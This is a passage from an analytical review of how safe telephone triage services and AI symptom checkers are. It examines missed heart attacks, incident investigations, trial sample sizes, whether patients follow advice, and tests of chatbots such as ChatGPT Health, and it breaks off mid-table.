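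Björkman and colleagues see the newer approach as more systematic, and nurses probably do learn something from hearing their own calls. But an employer may find it easier to coach a nurse than to admit that the software or the staffing is at fault. "Did not follow the software" is also a weak explanation for harm unless nurses follow it more closely in calls that end well. Björkman and colleagues cite observational studies in which experienced nurses opened the software only after the call, to confirm what they had already decided.

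### Missed heart attacks compared with ordinary calls

A case-control study supplies the missing comparison. It compares what happened beforehand to patients who had a rare outcome (the cases) and to similar patients who didn't (the controls). Erkelens and colleagues used as cases the 15 missed acute coronary syndromes, five heart attacks and ten cardiac deaths, that the nine services registered between 2013 and 2017. For each case they chose eight controls of the same sex and similar age who had called with chest discomfort or other symptoms suggestive of a heart attack. Of the 120 controls, 21 also had an acute coronary syndrome, but it wasn't missed.

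Two researchers listened to the recordings without knowing which group each call belonged to, and noted the symptoms, the medication and how the call was handled. The blinded GP panel described earlier gave each call two safety ratings.

| Feature | Cases | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Pain somewhere other than behind the breastbone or at the left front of the chest | 7 of 11 (64%) | 22 of 89 (25%) |
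| Takes cardiovascular medication | 5 of 13 (38%) | 59 of 92 (64%) |
| Nurse consulted the supervising GP | 13 of 15 (87%) | 59 of 120 (49%) |
| GP took over the call | 6 of 15 (40%) | 12 of 120 (10%) |
| High urgency (U1 or U2) | 5 of 15 (33%) | 90 of 120 (75%) |
| GP ratings of "unsafe" | 22 of 30 (73%) | 54 of 240 (23%) |

Some totals are smaller because the subject didn't come up in every call. With so few cases and more than 20 comparisons, one or two of the differences could easily be chance. Still, the differences make sense together, because these patients didn't sound like typical heart patients. Their pain was in the upper back, the shoulder or the pit of the stomach, and fewer of them were taking heart medication. The nurses seem to have found the calls difficult, since they consulted a doctor in 13 of the 15, but this didn't prevent the misses.

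These findings would do little to prevent the next death. If the controls are typical, treating everyone with pain in an unusual place as urgent would have meant seeing some 12,000 people urgently, about a quarter of the 50,000 contacts. They would have included nine or ten of the 15 missed cases, or one for about every 1,300 people seen. Pain in an unusual place is also more often harmless than pain behind the breastbone.

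The GPs' ratings of the two groups of calls also overlapped. They rated fatal or near-fatal calls "safe" a quarter of the time, and ordinary calls "unsafe" nearly a quarter of the time. If they applied the same standards to all 50,000 contacts, they would rate about 11,000 unsafe, and about 11 of those would have ended in a missed acute coronary syndrome. The GPs may have been stricter than usual because the researchers had told them that some calls had ended in serious cardiovascular events.

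Erkelens and colleagues conclude that their findings challenge the assumption that such events are preventable. They are right that nobody could have picked out these 15 callers in advance. But a fault in handling can be useless for prediction and still do a lot of the damage. The odds of an "unsafe" rating were about 9.5 times as high for the cases as for the controls. If the unsafe handling caused that whole difference, safe handling would have prevented about two thirds of the missed cases:

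0.73 × (1 − 1/9.5) ≈ 0.66.

That is an upper estimate, based on 15 patients and on ratings that agreed poorly. A confusing account of symptoms can also lead to both a poorly handled call and a missed heart attack. Even so, the comparison is at least as consistent with better calls saving some lives as with these deaths being unavoidable.

### What an investigator can learn from one death

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable than it was after learning that it happened. An investigator who knows that the caller died hears on the recording that the nurse gave no safety-net advice, and takes this as part of the cause. When the blinded GPs rated a call unsafe, the two reasons they gave most often were missing safety-net advice and a poor check for immediate danger. They also rated the calls of many controls unsafe, though nobody would have investigated those calls.

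An earlier Swedish study compared calls that had led to a claim with matched ordinary calls, and found that nurses asked more closed questions in the calls that led to claims. But Erkelens and colleagues point out that the assessors knew which calls those were.

Dutch services have tried to learn more from their investigations by pooling them. Van der Waerden reports that in early 2017 the inspectorate noticed the same kinds of event recurring and gave its anonymised data to InEen, the association of primary care organisations. InEen's *Leren van de top zes oorzaken van calamiteiten* (2020) analyses 107 reports of investigations from 2016 to 2018 into the diagnoses that services missed most often, including heart attack, stroke, sepsis and a clot in the lung. It concludes that staff had often wrongly assumed that things weren't so bad, and had paid too little attention to warning signs and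 to the worries of patients and relatives.

That is plausible, and the lead researcher acknowledged that the work had no scientific status. However, in the case-control study, callers had voiced concern in nine of the ten missed cases where this was known, but also in 60% of the controls, so treating every worried caller as an emergency would soon leave too few ambulances.

InEen now recommends a method called barrier failure analysis. A barrier is any step that should have stopped the harm, and the investigator asks why it failed. Van der Waerden gives the example of a nurse who consulted a doctor without using the agreed structure for such conversations, and a wrong diagnosis followed. Investigators using the older method would probably have recommended repeating the training. Using barrier failure analysis, they asked why the nurse had forgotten the training, found that the course had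 been too theoretical, and recommended practising handovers instead.

The inspectorate, IGJ, has moved in the same direction. In its report template (2024), it tells investigators to stick to the facts without value judgements. The template has separate boxes for the immediate context, such as workload or a bad interface, and for the organisational decisions behind it, such as rosters. Under its assessment framework, *Toetsingskader Calamiteitenrapportages Huisartsenposten* (2024), IGJ no longer checks whether the conditions for a proper investigation were in place, because it had found them adequate in recent years. The service's director now confirms that they were, with a tick or a standard sentence.

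Neutral wording may make an investigation fairer to the nurse, but the investigator still knows the outcome. To learn how often other nurses skip the same step without consequences, someone has to listen to ordinary calls too.

It is also hard to tell whether any of this works. Gaal and Ouwendijk report that their service had adopted nearly all the recommendations from the 2018 study but saw no clear fall in serious adverse events. They explain that new events tended to have slightly different causes from earlier ones. They may be right, but a fall would be hard to detect in a single service. A service with 100,000 contacts a year would average six events a year, and even without any improvement it would have three or fewer in about one year in seven.

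### Four deaths during the pandemic

A safety-body investigation also starts from deaths, but its investigators can look beyond one service. HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, published *NHS 111’s response to callers with Covid-19-related symptoms during the pandemic* in September 2022. It follows four men aged 45 to 66 who died in the spring of 2020 after they or their families had rung NHS 111 several times. One of them, Ali, was 66, had diabetes and high blood pressure, and had been coughing for three weeks. He and his wife made three calls in four days. A clinician rang back, and the advice was to stay at home. He collapsed later on the day of the third call.

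HSSIB found problems that an audit of triage decisions would have missed. In March 2020, the system answered only about half of its calls. An unanswered call has no urgency level and no recording, so accuracy studies don't include it. England had also set up a separate telephone service for Covid-19 in just under a week, with nearly 6,000 newly recruited call handlers. Their script had no questions about other illnesses such as diabetes, and they passed callers to a clinician only if the callers were too ill to do any of their usual activities. Many people with Covid-19 symptoms reached the ordinary NHS 111 service instead, which had no way to transfer them. NHS 111's rules required a clinician to assess patients with underlying conditions, but some were never assessed.

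The investigators asked for recordings from the Covid-19 service and received none, although the contract required them. HSSIB therefore recommended that future contracts meet NHS 111's normal standard for recording calls. It also recommended a review of the risks of relying more on telephone triage in national emergencies. NHS England replied that it would review such risks as part of its usual process for learning lessons.

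The four men's cases came from focus groups of families who wanted to share their experiences, so the investigation can't show how often callers died after being told to stay at home. The families of people who followed the same advice and recovered had no reason to come forward. To calculate a rate, someone would have to link the calls to death records, and even then most of the deaths might have happened whatever the advice.

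Coroners' inquests have the same limitation. In England and Wales, a coroner investigates deaths that seem unnatural or whose cause is unknown. The coroner can compel witnesses and reconstruct a call minute by minute, and if the evidence shows a risk of further deaths, must write to an organisation that could reduce that risk. But a death that a doctor certifies as a natural heart attack may never reach a coroner, and inquests don't cover patients who survive with a damaged heart.

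### Linked records and trials

Linking every call to later hospital and death records lets researchers find harm that nobody complained about and calculate how often it occurs. Surprisingly, they have rarely done this. Sexton, Dale and colleagues (2022), in *Service use, clinical outcomes and user experience associated with urgent care services*, reviewed 31 studies from two decades on telephone triage with software. Sixteen analysed routine data. Only four reported how many patients ended up in hospital, and these suggested that some callers had received advice that wasn't urgent enough.

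A hospital admission, like a later diagnosis, doesn't prove that the advice was wrong at the time or show whether the wait did any harm. The small number of serious adverse events is a problem even for large studies. At the Dutch rate, the 98,946 English calls that Sexton, Grimley and colleagues linked to hospital records in 2025 would include only about six.

A randomised trial could in principle show whether the service caused harm, because the groups should differ only in how it handled their calls. The main review is *Telephone consultation and triage* (Bunn, Byrne and Kendall, 2004), published by Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. It includes nine studies, five of them randomised trials, and a search in 2007 found no others to add. Its summary for the public describes telephone consultation as apparently safe, but only two of the nine studies reported on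 deaths.

*The effects of telephone consultation and triage on healthcare use* (Bunn, Byrne and Kendall, 2005), a journal version of the review, shows that those two trials can support few conclusions. Both compared nurses on the telephone with doctors handling out-of-hours calls, so neither tested remote advice against seeing every patient. The smaller trial found no difference in deaths within seven days, with a 95% confidence interval from 3 fewer to 4 more per 100 patients. Four extra deaths per 100 would be more than 600 times the Dutch rate of serious adverse events. The review gives the larger trial's interval as 0.00 to 0.00, but rounding to two decimals would hide a difference of several hundred deaths per 100,000.

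The larger trial, *Safety and effectiveness of nurse telephone consultation in out of hours primary care* (Lattimer and colleagues, 1998), covered 14,492 calls in a year. At the Dutch rate, its two groups combined would have had about one serious adverse event.

The ESTEEM trial, which Campbell and colleagues published in 2014, tested telephone triage in ordinary daytime general practice. They assigned 42 English practices to triage by a GP, triage by a nurse, or usual care, and enrolled about 21,000 patients who had asked for a same-day appointment. GP triage increased the number of contacts over the next four weeks by a third, and nurse triage increased it by nearly half. Eight patients died within seven days: five after GP triage, two after nurse triage and one in usual care. The researchers judged that the deaths were unrelated to the triage, but eight deaths are too few to show whether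 triage was safe.

### How many contacts it takes

When a study finds no serious harm at all, the true rate may still be well above zero. If each contact carries a risk *p*, the chance of seeing no events in *n* contacts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

e^(−*np*) = 0.05, so *np* ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

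A trial with 7,000 patients in one group and no serious adverse events can therefore rule out only rates above about 43 per 100,000, seven times the Dutch figure. To rule out a rate above 6 per 100,000, a study would need 50,000 contacts without a serious adverse event.

Comparing two services takes far more. Suppose one has a rate of 6 per 100,000 and the other is twice as dangerous. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

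*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.00006 + 0.00012) / (0.00012 − 0.00006)² ≈ 390,000 contacts.

One group would then have about 24 events and the other 47. A few dozen general practices could not run a trial of that size, but a country could. Dutch services together handle the required 780,000 contacts in about ten weeks, and could in theory assign two versions of their software at random. In practice the trial would need more contacts, because calls to the same service resemble each other.

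Limiting the trial to chest discomfort would reduce the number of contacts needed in each group to about 78,000, because the rate of missed acute coronary syndrome is five times as high. The nine services in the case-control study would still take nearly 16 years to collect them.

Counting all deaths avoids having to decide which ones the advice caused, but it requires a very large trial. In ESTEEM, about 38 patients per 100,000 died within a week, mostly or entirely from causes that triage couldn't have changed. A trial would need about 1.8 million patients in each group to detect an increase of six deaths per 100,000 over that rate.

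A trial that found more of the harm could be much smaller. To detect a doubling in harm, each group needs about 23.5/*p* contacts, where *p* is the rate of harm detected. If services now report one in ten of the serious adverse events that occur, a trial that found all of them would need about 39,000 contacts in each group instead of 390,000.

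## What patients report, understand and do

Good advice protects a patient only if it rests on the right facts and the patient carries it out. Four things have to go right: the person reports the relevant facts, the adviser asks for whatever is missing, the person understands the advice, and the person acts on it. If each link holds nine times in ten, the chance that all four hold is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66.

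About a third of patients would drop out somewhere along the way, although no single link looks bad.

Multiplying the four figures assumes that they are independent, so that getting past one link doesn't change a patient's chance of getting past the next. Failures probably cluster, because someone who is frightened or speaks little of the language may leave out a symptom and also misunderstand the answer. With a tenth of all patients failing at each link, 90% would get past all four if the same patients failed every time, but only 60% would if no patient failed twice.

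One link can also make up for another. Suppose patients volunteer the decisive fact 90% of the time, and the adviser asks about it in 90% of the remaining cases. The adviser then learns the fact 99% of the time, and the total rises to 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.80. In the Dutch test calls, staff asked only 21% of the obligatory questions. If the adviser asked at that rate, the total would be about 0.75. Patients also sometimes avoid harm by ignoring bad advice.

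Nearly 18% of the 20.6 million calls made to NHS 111 each year, or about 3.7 million, end before the caller speaks to an adviser (Pilbery, Lewis and Simpson, 2026, *Emergency department attendance by callers to NHS111 who end the call*).

### What NHS 111 callers did next

Researchers can check whether callers follow advice by linking call records to the records of other services. Nakubulwa, Greenfield and colleagues (2022), in *To what extent do callers follow the advice given*, did this for London calls from October 2013 to September 2017. They counted callers as following the advice if the next service they used matched it or, for self-care, if they used no other service. Lewis, Stone and colleagues (2021), in *Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice*, checked for emergency department visits within 48 hours of 3.6 million adult calls in Yorkshire and the Humber from almost the same years.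 The Australian figures below come from Tran, Gibson and colleagues (2017), in *Compliance with telephone triage advice among adults aged 45 years and older*.

| Advice | London: followed it | Australia: followed it | Yorkshire: went to an emergency department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance | 69% | – | 70% |
| Emergency department | 42% | 69% | 69% |
| Doctor or other primary care | 35% | 65% | 8.5% |
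| Self-care | 83% | 78% | 18% |

Overall, Londoners followed the advice in 49% of calls. Gaps in the records explain part of this low figure. The London data covered out-of-hours GPs but not daytime surgeries, so a caller who rang at night and saw their own GP in the morning appears to have sought no further care. Of the callers whom NHS 111 sent to primary care, 54% have no further contact on record. The same gap inflates the self-care figure, because a caller who was told to stay at home but saw their own GP counts as having followed the advice. The advice was missing from two thirds of the records.

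The difference between 42% in London and 69% in Yorkshire for emergency departments is partly due to how the studies defined following the advice. The London study counted someone who saw an out-of-hours GP first and then went to hospital as not following it, while the Yorkshire study would have counted the hospital visit. But 34% of the Londoners had no further contact with any recorded service, so the London figure would have been only 66% even if everyone else had gone to an emergency department.

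*An analysis of NHS 111 demand for primary care services* (Pilbery, Smith and colleagues, 2024) included the missing GP records. It followed 56,102 calls from the Bradford area in 2021 that ended with advice to contact primary care. Within 72 hours, 48% of callers had contacted primary care first, 14% had contacted another service first, and 39% had no contact with any recorded service. Only 58% of the primary care contacts happened within the time NHS 111 had set. Overall, 28% of callers contacted primary care first and within the set time. Among those who needed primary care within an hour, 22% did.

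The callers are not to blame for all of this, since a person can understand the advice, ring the surgery and find no appointment. The figures may be worse than usual because the year included a Covid-19 lockdown and the records left out pharmacists. They still show that whether patients act on advice depends partly on the health service.

Going against the advice is sometimes the right thing to do. In Yorkshire, hospitals admitted 37% of the people who came to an emergency department after NHS 111 had advised primary care or self-care, but only 16% of those who came because NHS 111 had told them to. People who go against the advice are a selected group. Some got worse after the call, and a GP had probably sent others. Some may have been following safety-net advice, which the records would show as going against the original advice. Lewis and colleagues conclude that NHS 111 mis-triages many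 hundreds of thousands of cases a year, but their data can't separate those errors from illnesses that developed after the call.

The 18% figure for self-care calls for similar caution. Half of those who went to hospital had arrived within about an hour of the call, which left little time for their condition to worsen. The category also includes callers who hung up before getting a recommendation and so had no advice to follow.

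Surveys show patients following triage advice more often than records do. Lake and colleagues cite one review with median rates of 66% for advice to see a doctor, 75% for urgent care and 77% for self-care, and note that rates are slightly higher when patients report their own behaviour. *A scoping review on the use and usefulness of online symptom checkers* cites 88% for telephone triage, compared with 67.5% for NHS 111's online service. The linked records show no overall rate near 88%, so the gap between telephone and website is more believable than either number.

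Misunderstandings are harder to find in records, because nobody writes down what the caller thought the nurse said. Nakubulwa and colleagues cite earlier research in which a main reason callers did not follow advice was that they had heard something different from what the service recorded. An auditor with only the database would wrongly count these callers as having refused the advice.

### Do symptom checkers change people's plans?

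Most studies of symptom checkers ask users what they plan to do, because what users do after closing the page usually can't be tracked. Winn, Somai and colleagues (2019), in *Association of Use of Online Symptom Checkers With Patients’ Plans*, analysed 158,083 sessions with the American checker Buoy. Among users who had a plan both before and after, 32% lowered its urgency, 65% kept it the same and 4% raised it. The share who were unsure what to do fell from 34% to 21%. In a British general practice where patients used Ada, 12.8% said they would seek less urgent care and 1.2% more urgent care, according to *Evaluation of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy and Usability of a Symptom Checker*. Neither study could show whether the changes were for the better.

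Gellert, Orzechowski and colleagues (2023) work for Infermedica, which makes the symptom checker Symptomate. In *A multinational survey of patient utilization*, they surveyed 2,113 Symptomate users. Of those advised to care for themselves, 70% planned to follow the advice, as did 67% of those advised to see a doctor. Of those advised to go to an emergency department, only 12% planned to go, while 55% planned to see a doctor instead and 24% planned to stay at home.

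Symptomate had sent 34% of these users to emergency care, and many of them were probably right to doubt it. But those with a real emergency had no way of knowing that the advice was right for them. Over-triage can therefore make the people who most need emergency care less likely to follow advice to seek it. Stated intentions may also understate how often people follow the advice. In *Patient Perspectives on the Usefulness of an Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Symptom Checker*, 14 of 26 users whom a checker had sent to an emergency department reported going.

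Only about 1% of Symptomate's users answered the survey. Gellert and colleagues report that the share of undecided users fell from 40.5% to 30.2%, but the 30.2% appears to be the sum of the percentages for three separate groups (9.8, 11.2 and 9.2). Weighting the groups by size gives about 10%, so the checker left far fewer people undecided than its makers reported.

Researchers need cases with known answers to find out whether people's decisions improve. Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) used such cases in a March 2024 trial, reported in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*. Each of 600 people in Germany read one of 27 cases that real patients had written, chose a level of care, saw a results screen from either Ada or ChatGPT, and chose again. Because the researchers had entered the symptoms, the trial tested only what people understand and do, and it measured what they do only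 by the choice they stated.

| Correct choices | Before Ada | After Ada | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies | 64% | 82% | 68% | 91% |
| Doctor, not an emergency | 83% | 83% | 84% | 86% |
| Self-care | 13% | 37% | 16% | 8% |
| All cases | 53% | 65% | 55% | 54% |

Ada's advice helped people recognise when they could stay at home, while ChatGPT's led some of them to decide against it. The gains in emergencies could be due to chance, since the percentages are consistent with only 22 people in each group. Most participants kept their first choice after seeing the advice (73% with Ada and 83% with ChatGPT).

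Interviews with another 24 people suggest why people tend to seek more care when they get a mixed message. One participant had been fairly sure that a case wasn't urgent until ChatGPT listed the worst possibilities first. The participant still thought these were unlikely, but felt confused and chose more urgent care. Others also responded to contradictory information by deciding to see a doctor quickly.

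### 1,298 people and ten imagined illnesses

Many people now use language models for this purpose. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of triage advice from chatbots, cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41%, or about one in eight American adults, said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional.

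*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a study from Oxford, is the most thorough test of what patients report, understand and do, short of studying real illness. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, with conditions ranging from a common cold to a clot in the lung, and revised each until they agreed on the best course of action. In one, the participant is a 20-year-old student who suddenly gets a terrible headache at the cinema on a Friday night. Each scenario also included irrelevant details of the person's life and medical history, so participants had to work out what mattered.

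The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. Three groups each used a chatbot running a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), without knowing which. People in the fourth group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the NHS website. Participants chose one of five dispositions, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Most did two scenarios, and each group gave 600 answers.

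Bean and colleagues also tested the models alone on the scenarios. GPT-4o chose the right disposition 64.7% of the time, Command R+ 55.5% and Llama 3 48.8%.

| Stage | Relevant condition | Right disposition |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | about 69% | Not reported |
| Participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

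The fall from 94.9% to under 34.5% has received most of the attention. The gap for triage is much smaller, about 12 points, and for Llama 3 it could be due to chance. The models alone chose the wrong disposition 44% of the time, so a participant who gave the model every detail and followed its advice exactly would still have been wrong about as often.

The comparison with the control group matters more for anyone deciding whether to consult a chatbot. People using the models chose the right disposition about as often as controls using their usual sources, and both groups tended to underestimate the urgency. The controls had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

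### Where the facts got lost

Judging roughly from the conditions column, more was lost between the models' answers and the participants' final answers than between the scenario and the models. When participants described the scenario, the models mentioned a relevant condition about 72% as often as when they had the full text (69 divided by 94.9). Participants then gave a relevant condition in their final answers at most half as often as the models had mentioned one (34.5 divided by 69).

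One reason is that the models usually suggested other conditions alongside the right one. They suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of those were relevant. Participants listed 1.33 on average, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they did barely better than if they had picked from the model's list at random. When asked to justify a choice, one participant said that the AI had seemed pretty confident.

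Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, one for each pairing of model and scenario. In 16, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant added symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked, and in the other nine they never did. One participant given the gallstones scenario left out where the pain was, how bad it was and how often it came. The models also made mistakes. One gave too much weight to the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the problem, and another recommended the Australian emergency number to someone in Britain.

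Two people described the student's headache to GPT-4o in very similar words. Both mentioned terrible pain, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only the second said that the headache had come on suddenly, a classic sign of a bleed around the brain. The scenario was such a bleed. GPT-4o correctly told the second person to seek emergency care, but told the first to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues present this as an extreme case of inconsistency, although the two messages differed on this sign.

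The first answer was still dangerous, because a severe headache with a stiff neck can also be a sign of meningitis. But the first two links contributed to the failure as much as the model's judgment did. One question about how the headache began would have removed the difference between the two users. The Dutch test callers with bruises or a bumped head also depended on being asked this kind of question.

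### Objections to the Oxford study

All three models are from 2024 and well behind what people use now. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models would probably score higher on medical tests, but say it is unclear whether users would benefit. Their results give some reason to doubt it, because they found almost no relationship between a model's score on relevant exam questions and how well people did when using it. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%.

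The participants were also reading about a headache instead of having one, which could push the results either way. A person in real pain can answer questions that the script doesn't cover, and has a strong reason to keep asking. But the participants had every relevant fact in front of them, while a real patient may forget some or be too frightened to type clearly.

Each participant received £2.25 for two scenarios and two questionnaires, and someone with nothing at stake may type one line and stop. Low effort could explain part of the gap between participants and models working alone, but it can't easily explain why the chatbot users did no better than the controls, who got the same pay for the same task. The small number of scenarios also limits the study, as it did the test-call studies.

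### Software in the patient's place

Recruiting 1,298 people is slow, so many developers have a second language model play the patient. Bean and colleagues tried this with their own scenarios, telling GPT-4o to act as a patient without medical knowledge, use lay language and invent no symptoms. They had it consult each of the three models ten times per scenario.

The simulated patients chose the right disposition in 57.3% of the 300 conversations, compared with about 43% for people. The simulated patients' score was almost the same as the models' score with no patient involved. In 26 of the 30 pairings of model and scenario, the ten simulated patients either all got the disposition right or all got it wrong. Ten people given the same scenario would rarely agree so closely. Because the repetitions varied so little, the 300 conversations provided little more information than 30 would have.

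The simulations were of little use even for identifying which scenarios people find hard. In scenarios where simulated patients scored 10 points higher, people using GPT-4o scored only about 3 points higher, and people using Command R+ about 2. Simulated scores for naming a relevant condition didn't predict the human scores at all.

Later work points to the same weakness. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks outside medicine. The simulators were too cooperative and lacked the frustration and vagueness of real users, so the systems under test succeeded more often with them than with people. *Multi-Stage Patient Role-Playing Framework for Realistic Clinical Interactions* (2026) describes simulated patients as too polite and orderly. In *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026), simulated patients hesitated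 less and used more varied words than human actors playing patients with breathing problems. Actors only imitate patients, so simulated patients may differ even more from people who are actually breathless.

*Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025) describes a chatbot that followed medical flowcharts with 99.1% accuracy over 37,200 tests, all on simulated conversations. The figure shows that the software can interpret a clear answer. In the psychiatric test by Weilnhammer and colleagues, a language model wrote the users' messages and had to include every clinical fact needed for the right answer, so the test did not measure whether patients would report those facts. Both designs suit a test of judgment, but their scores are closer to an upper limit on performance with real users than to a prediction of it.

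### Whether newer models narrow the gap

Some researchers make the simulated patient difficult on purpose. In *VeriSim* (2026), the accuracy of two older open medical models, Meditron-70B and OpenBioLLM-70B, fell from about 79% to 63% when the simulated patients communicated poorly. Human reviewers rated the patients' realism at 4.05 out of 5, but a conversation can seem realistic to reviewers without predicting what real people would do.

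*MedRoundsQA* (2026) tests diagnosis rather than triage, but it makes a fairer comparison because doctors question the same simulated patient as the models. A flaw in the simulation would therefore affect both. On 60 hard cases, resident physicians reached the right diagnosis 48% of the time, against about 27% for the models. A model that diagnosed heart failure when the patient was informative could reach the wrong diagnosis when the patient was vague, even though the clinical facts were the same. The model that asked the fewest questions stopped after five turns and was right in 25% of cases.

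At this stage, a doctor mostly asks questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the one they finally accepted. Most medical tests of language models supply that history, so the model doesn't have to ask for it.

Google researchers Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to ask for missing context. Its screen shows the clarifying questions in the conversation and the best answer so far in a separate column. In a blinded trial, 130 people used both this version and the ordinary one for a health question of their own, in random order. They rated the questioning version as more helpful, more relevant and better tailored to their situation. In earlier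 interviews, people valued being asked questions, even when this delayed the answer by several turns.

This trial meets two of the objections to the Oxford study, since it used a newer model and participants had real concerns. But the researchers measured what people thought of the conversation, not whether they ended up with the right disposition. Satisfaction is weak evidence of that, as the New Zealand test calls showed. Participants were also told not to act on what the chatbot said, so the trial did not test the fourth link.

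These newer studies suggest that missing facts still cause errors and that people will put up with more questions. None of them repeats the Oxford comparison, which scored people's decisions with and without a model's help, so it is still unclear how far a 2026 model would raise the 44%.

Flashman (2026), in *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*, suggests improving the patient's side of the conversation and asks whether the NHS should help people use chatbots safely. Lessons in using chatbots might help someone preparing for an appointment, but they would do less for a student with a sudden headache, who may not know that the sudden onset is important. A model that asks how the headache began can help that student without any lessons.

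## The 2026 test of ChatGPT Health and its replication

The best-known audit of a health chatbot in 2026 allowed one message and one answer, whereas people in the Oxford study could go back and forth with a chatbot. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT meant for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, a team at Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York, started testing it. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies. The arithmetic is right, but the figure covers 64 answers about two illnesses, and doctors disagree about the correct advice for one of them.

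### One message and one letter

The team wrote 30 scenarios from 21 fields of medicine, each in two versions. One version gives only symptoms and history, and the other adds findings such as blood pressure or laboratory results. The team submitted each of the 60 vignettes 16 times, once for every combination of four details: the patient's race, the patient's sex, whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms, and whether something such as poor insurance made it hard to get care. Each submission was a new conversation, which gave 960 answers in total. According to the team's log, a version of GPT-5-mini produced them.

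Every message carried the same instructions. ChatGPT Health had to use only the information in the message, explain its advice in at most 150 words, state its confidence and choose one of four options: A (monitor at home), B (see a doctor in the next few weeks), C (see a doctor within 24–48 hours) or D (go to the emergency department now). It had to choose even if it would normally ask clarifying questions. Researchers call this format, in which a model must pick one option from a list, forced choice.

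Three physicians on the team independently set the correct levels and agreed almost perfectly (kappa 0.90, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). Panels judging telephone calls have agreed far less. One likely reason for the difference is that all three physicians worked from the same guidelines, which one of them had compiled. They accepted two neighbouring levels for half of the vignettes. The table covers the other 30, which had a single correct answer.

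| Correct level | Vignettes | Answers | Correct | Correct with findings | Correct with symptoms only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35% | 66% | 5% |
| B: doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93% | 97% | 89% |
| C: doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 77% | 86% | 68% |
| D: emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48% | 44% | 53% |

The low score for home care is partly due to the answer key. One scenario is a young man with a sore throat and a slight fever. When the message included a negative test for strep, a bacterial infection, all 16 of ChatGPT Health's answers recommended staying at home. Without the test result, 13 of 16 recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours, and some of the explanations mentioned the need to check for strep. The correct answer in the key was still "monitor at home", although the message no longer included the test result that made this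 safe. Another home-care scenario is blood in the urine after exercise, for which it is reasonable to recommend a test first. ChatGPT Health sent none of the home-care patients to an emergency department.

### Friends, relatives and a crisis banner

Of the four details, only the comment from a friend or relative had a statistically significant effect. In the borderline vignettes, which had two acceptable levels, the advice shifted in 8 of 240 answers (3.3%) without a comment and 32 of 240 (13.3%) with one. Ramaswamy and colleagues report an odds ratio of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), while the raw counts give about 4.5. The reported ratio is larger because it comes from a statistical model that compares answers to the same vignette, which removes differences between easy and hard cases.

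The article's abstract attributes this to family or friends playing down the symptoms, but the team also tested comments that were false alarms. Of the 40 shifts, 21 were towards less urgent care and 19 towards more urgent care. Eight of the 40 happened without any comment, and 30 of the 32 that followed a comment stayed within the acceptable range. In the clear cases that needed a doctor within 48 hours or sooner, under-triage was slightly lower with a comment (13%) than without one (18%), a difference that could be chance. Comments do seem to change the advice in borderline cases, but these results are weak evidence that reassurance makes ChatGPT Health less cautious.

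The test was too small to settle whether a patient's race affects under-triage. ChatGPT Health under-triaged in 17.0% of answers about Black patients and 14.3% of answers about white patients, and the data are compatible with a rate for Black patients anywhere from 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher than the rate for white patients.

The team also checked when ChatGPT Health showed a banner with the number of a suicide crisis line. The banner appeared for only four of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts. In one scenario, it appeared in all 16 answers when the message described only symptoms, but in none when the message also included normal blood results, which don't indicate the risk of suicide.

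The further claim that the banner appeared more reliably for patients at lower risk has less support. The banner appeared in 16 of 96 answers when the patient had active suicidal thoughts and a method in mind, and in 23 of 96 when the patient had such thoughts but no method. All 16 banners came from one scenario and all 23 from another.

### The four vignettes behind the 52%

Only four of the clear vignettes were emergencies: an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, each with and without findings. The asthma patient is 36, has been wheezing for 12 hours and has used a rescue inhaler four times with partial relief. In the version with findings, his oxygen level is 93–94%, he exhales at about 60% of his best rate, and the carbon dioxide in his blood is slightly raised. People breathing fast during an attack normally have low carbon dioxide, so a raised level suggests he is tiring.

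Diabetic ketoacidosis is a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood when the body lacks insulin. The patient is 23, has type 1 diabetes, and is thirsty, slightly nauseated and urinating a lot. He is alert and can keep down sips of water. Some versions of the message include his blood results, which meet the definition of mild ketoacidosis.

After the journal's reviewers raised questions, the team added four textbook emergencies. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* gives the number of under-triaged answers for each condition.

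| Emergency | With findings | Symptoms only | Total under-triaged |
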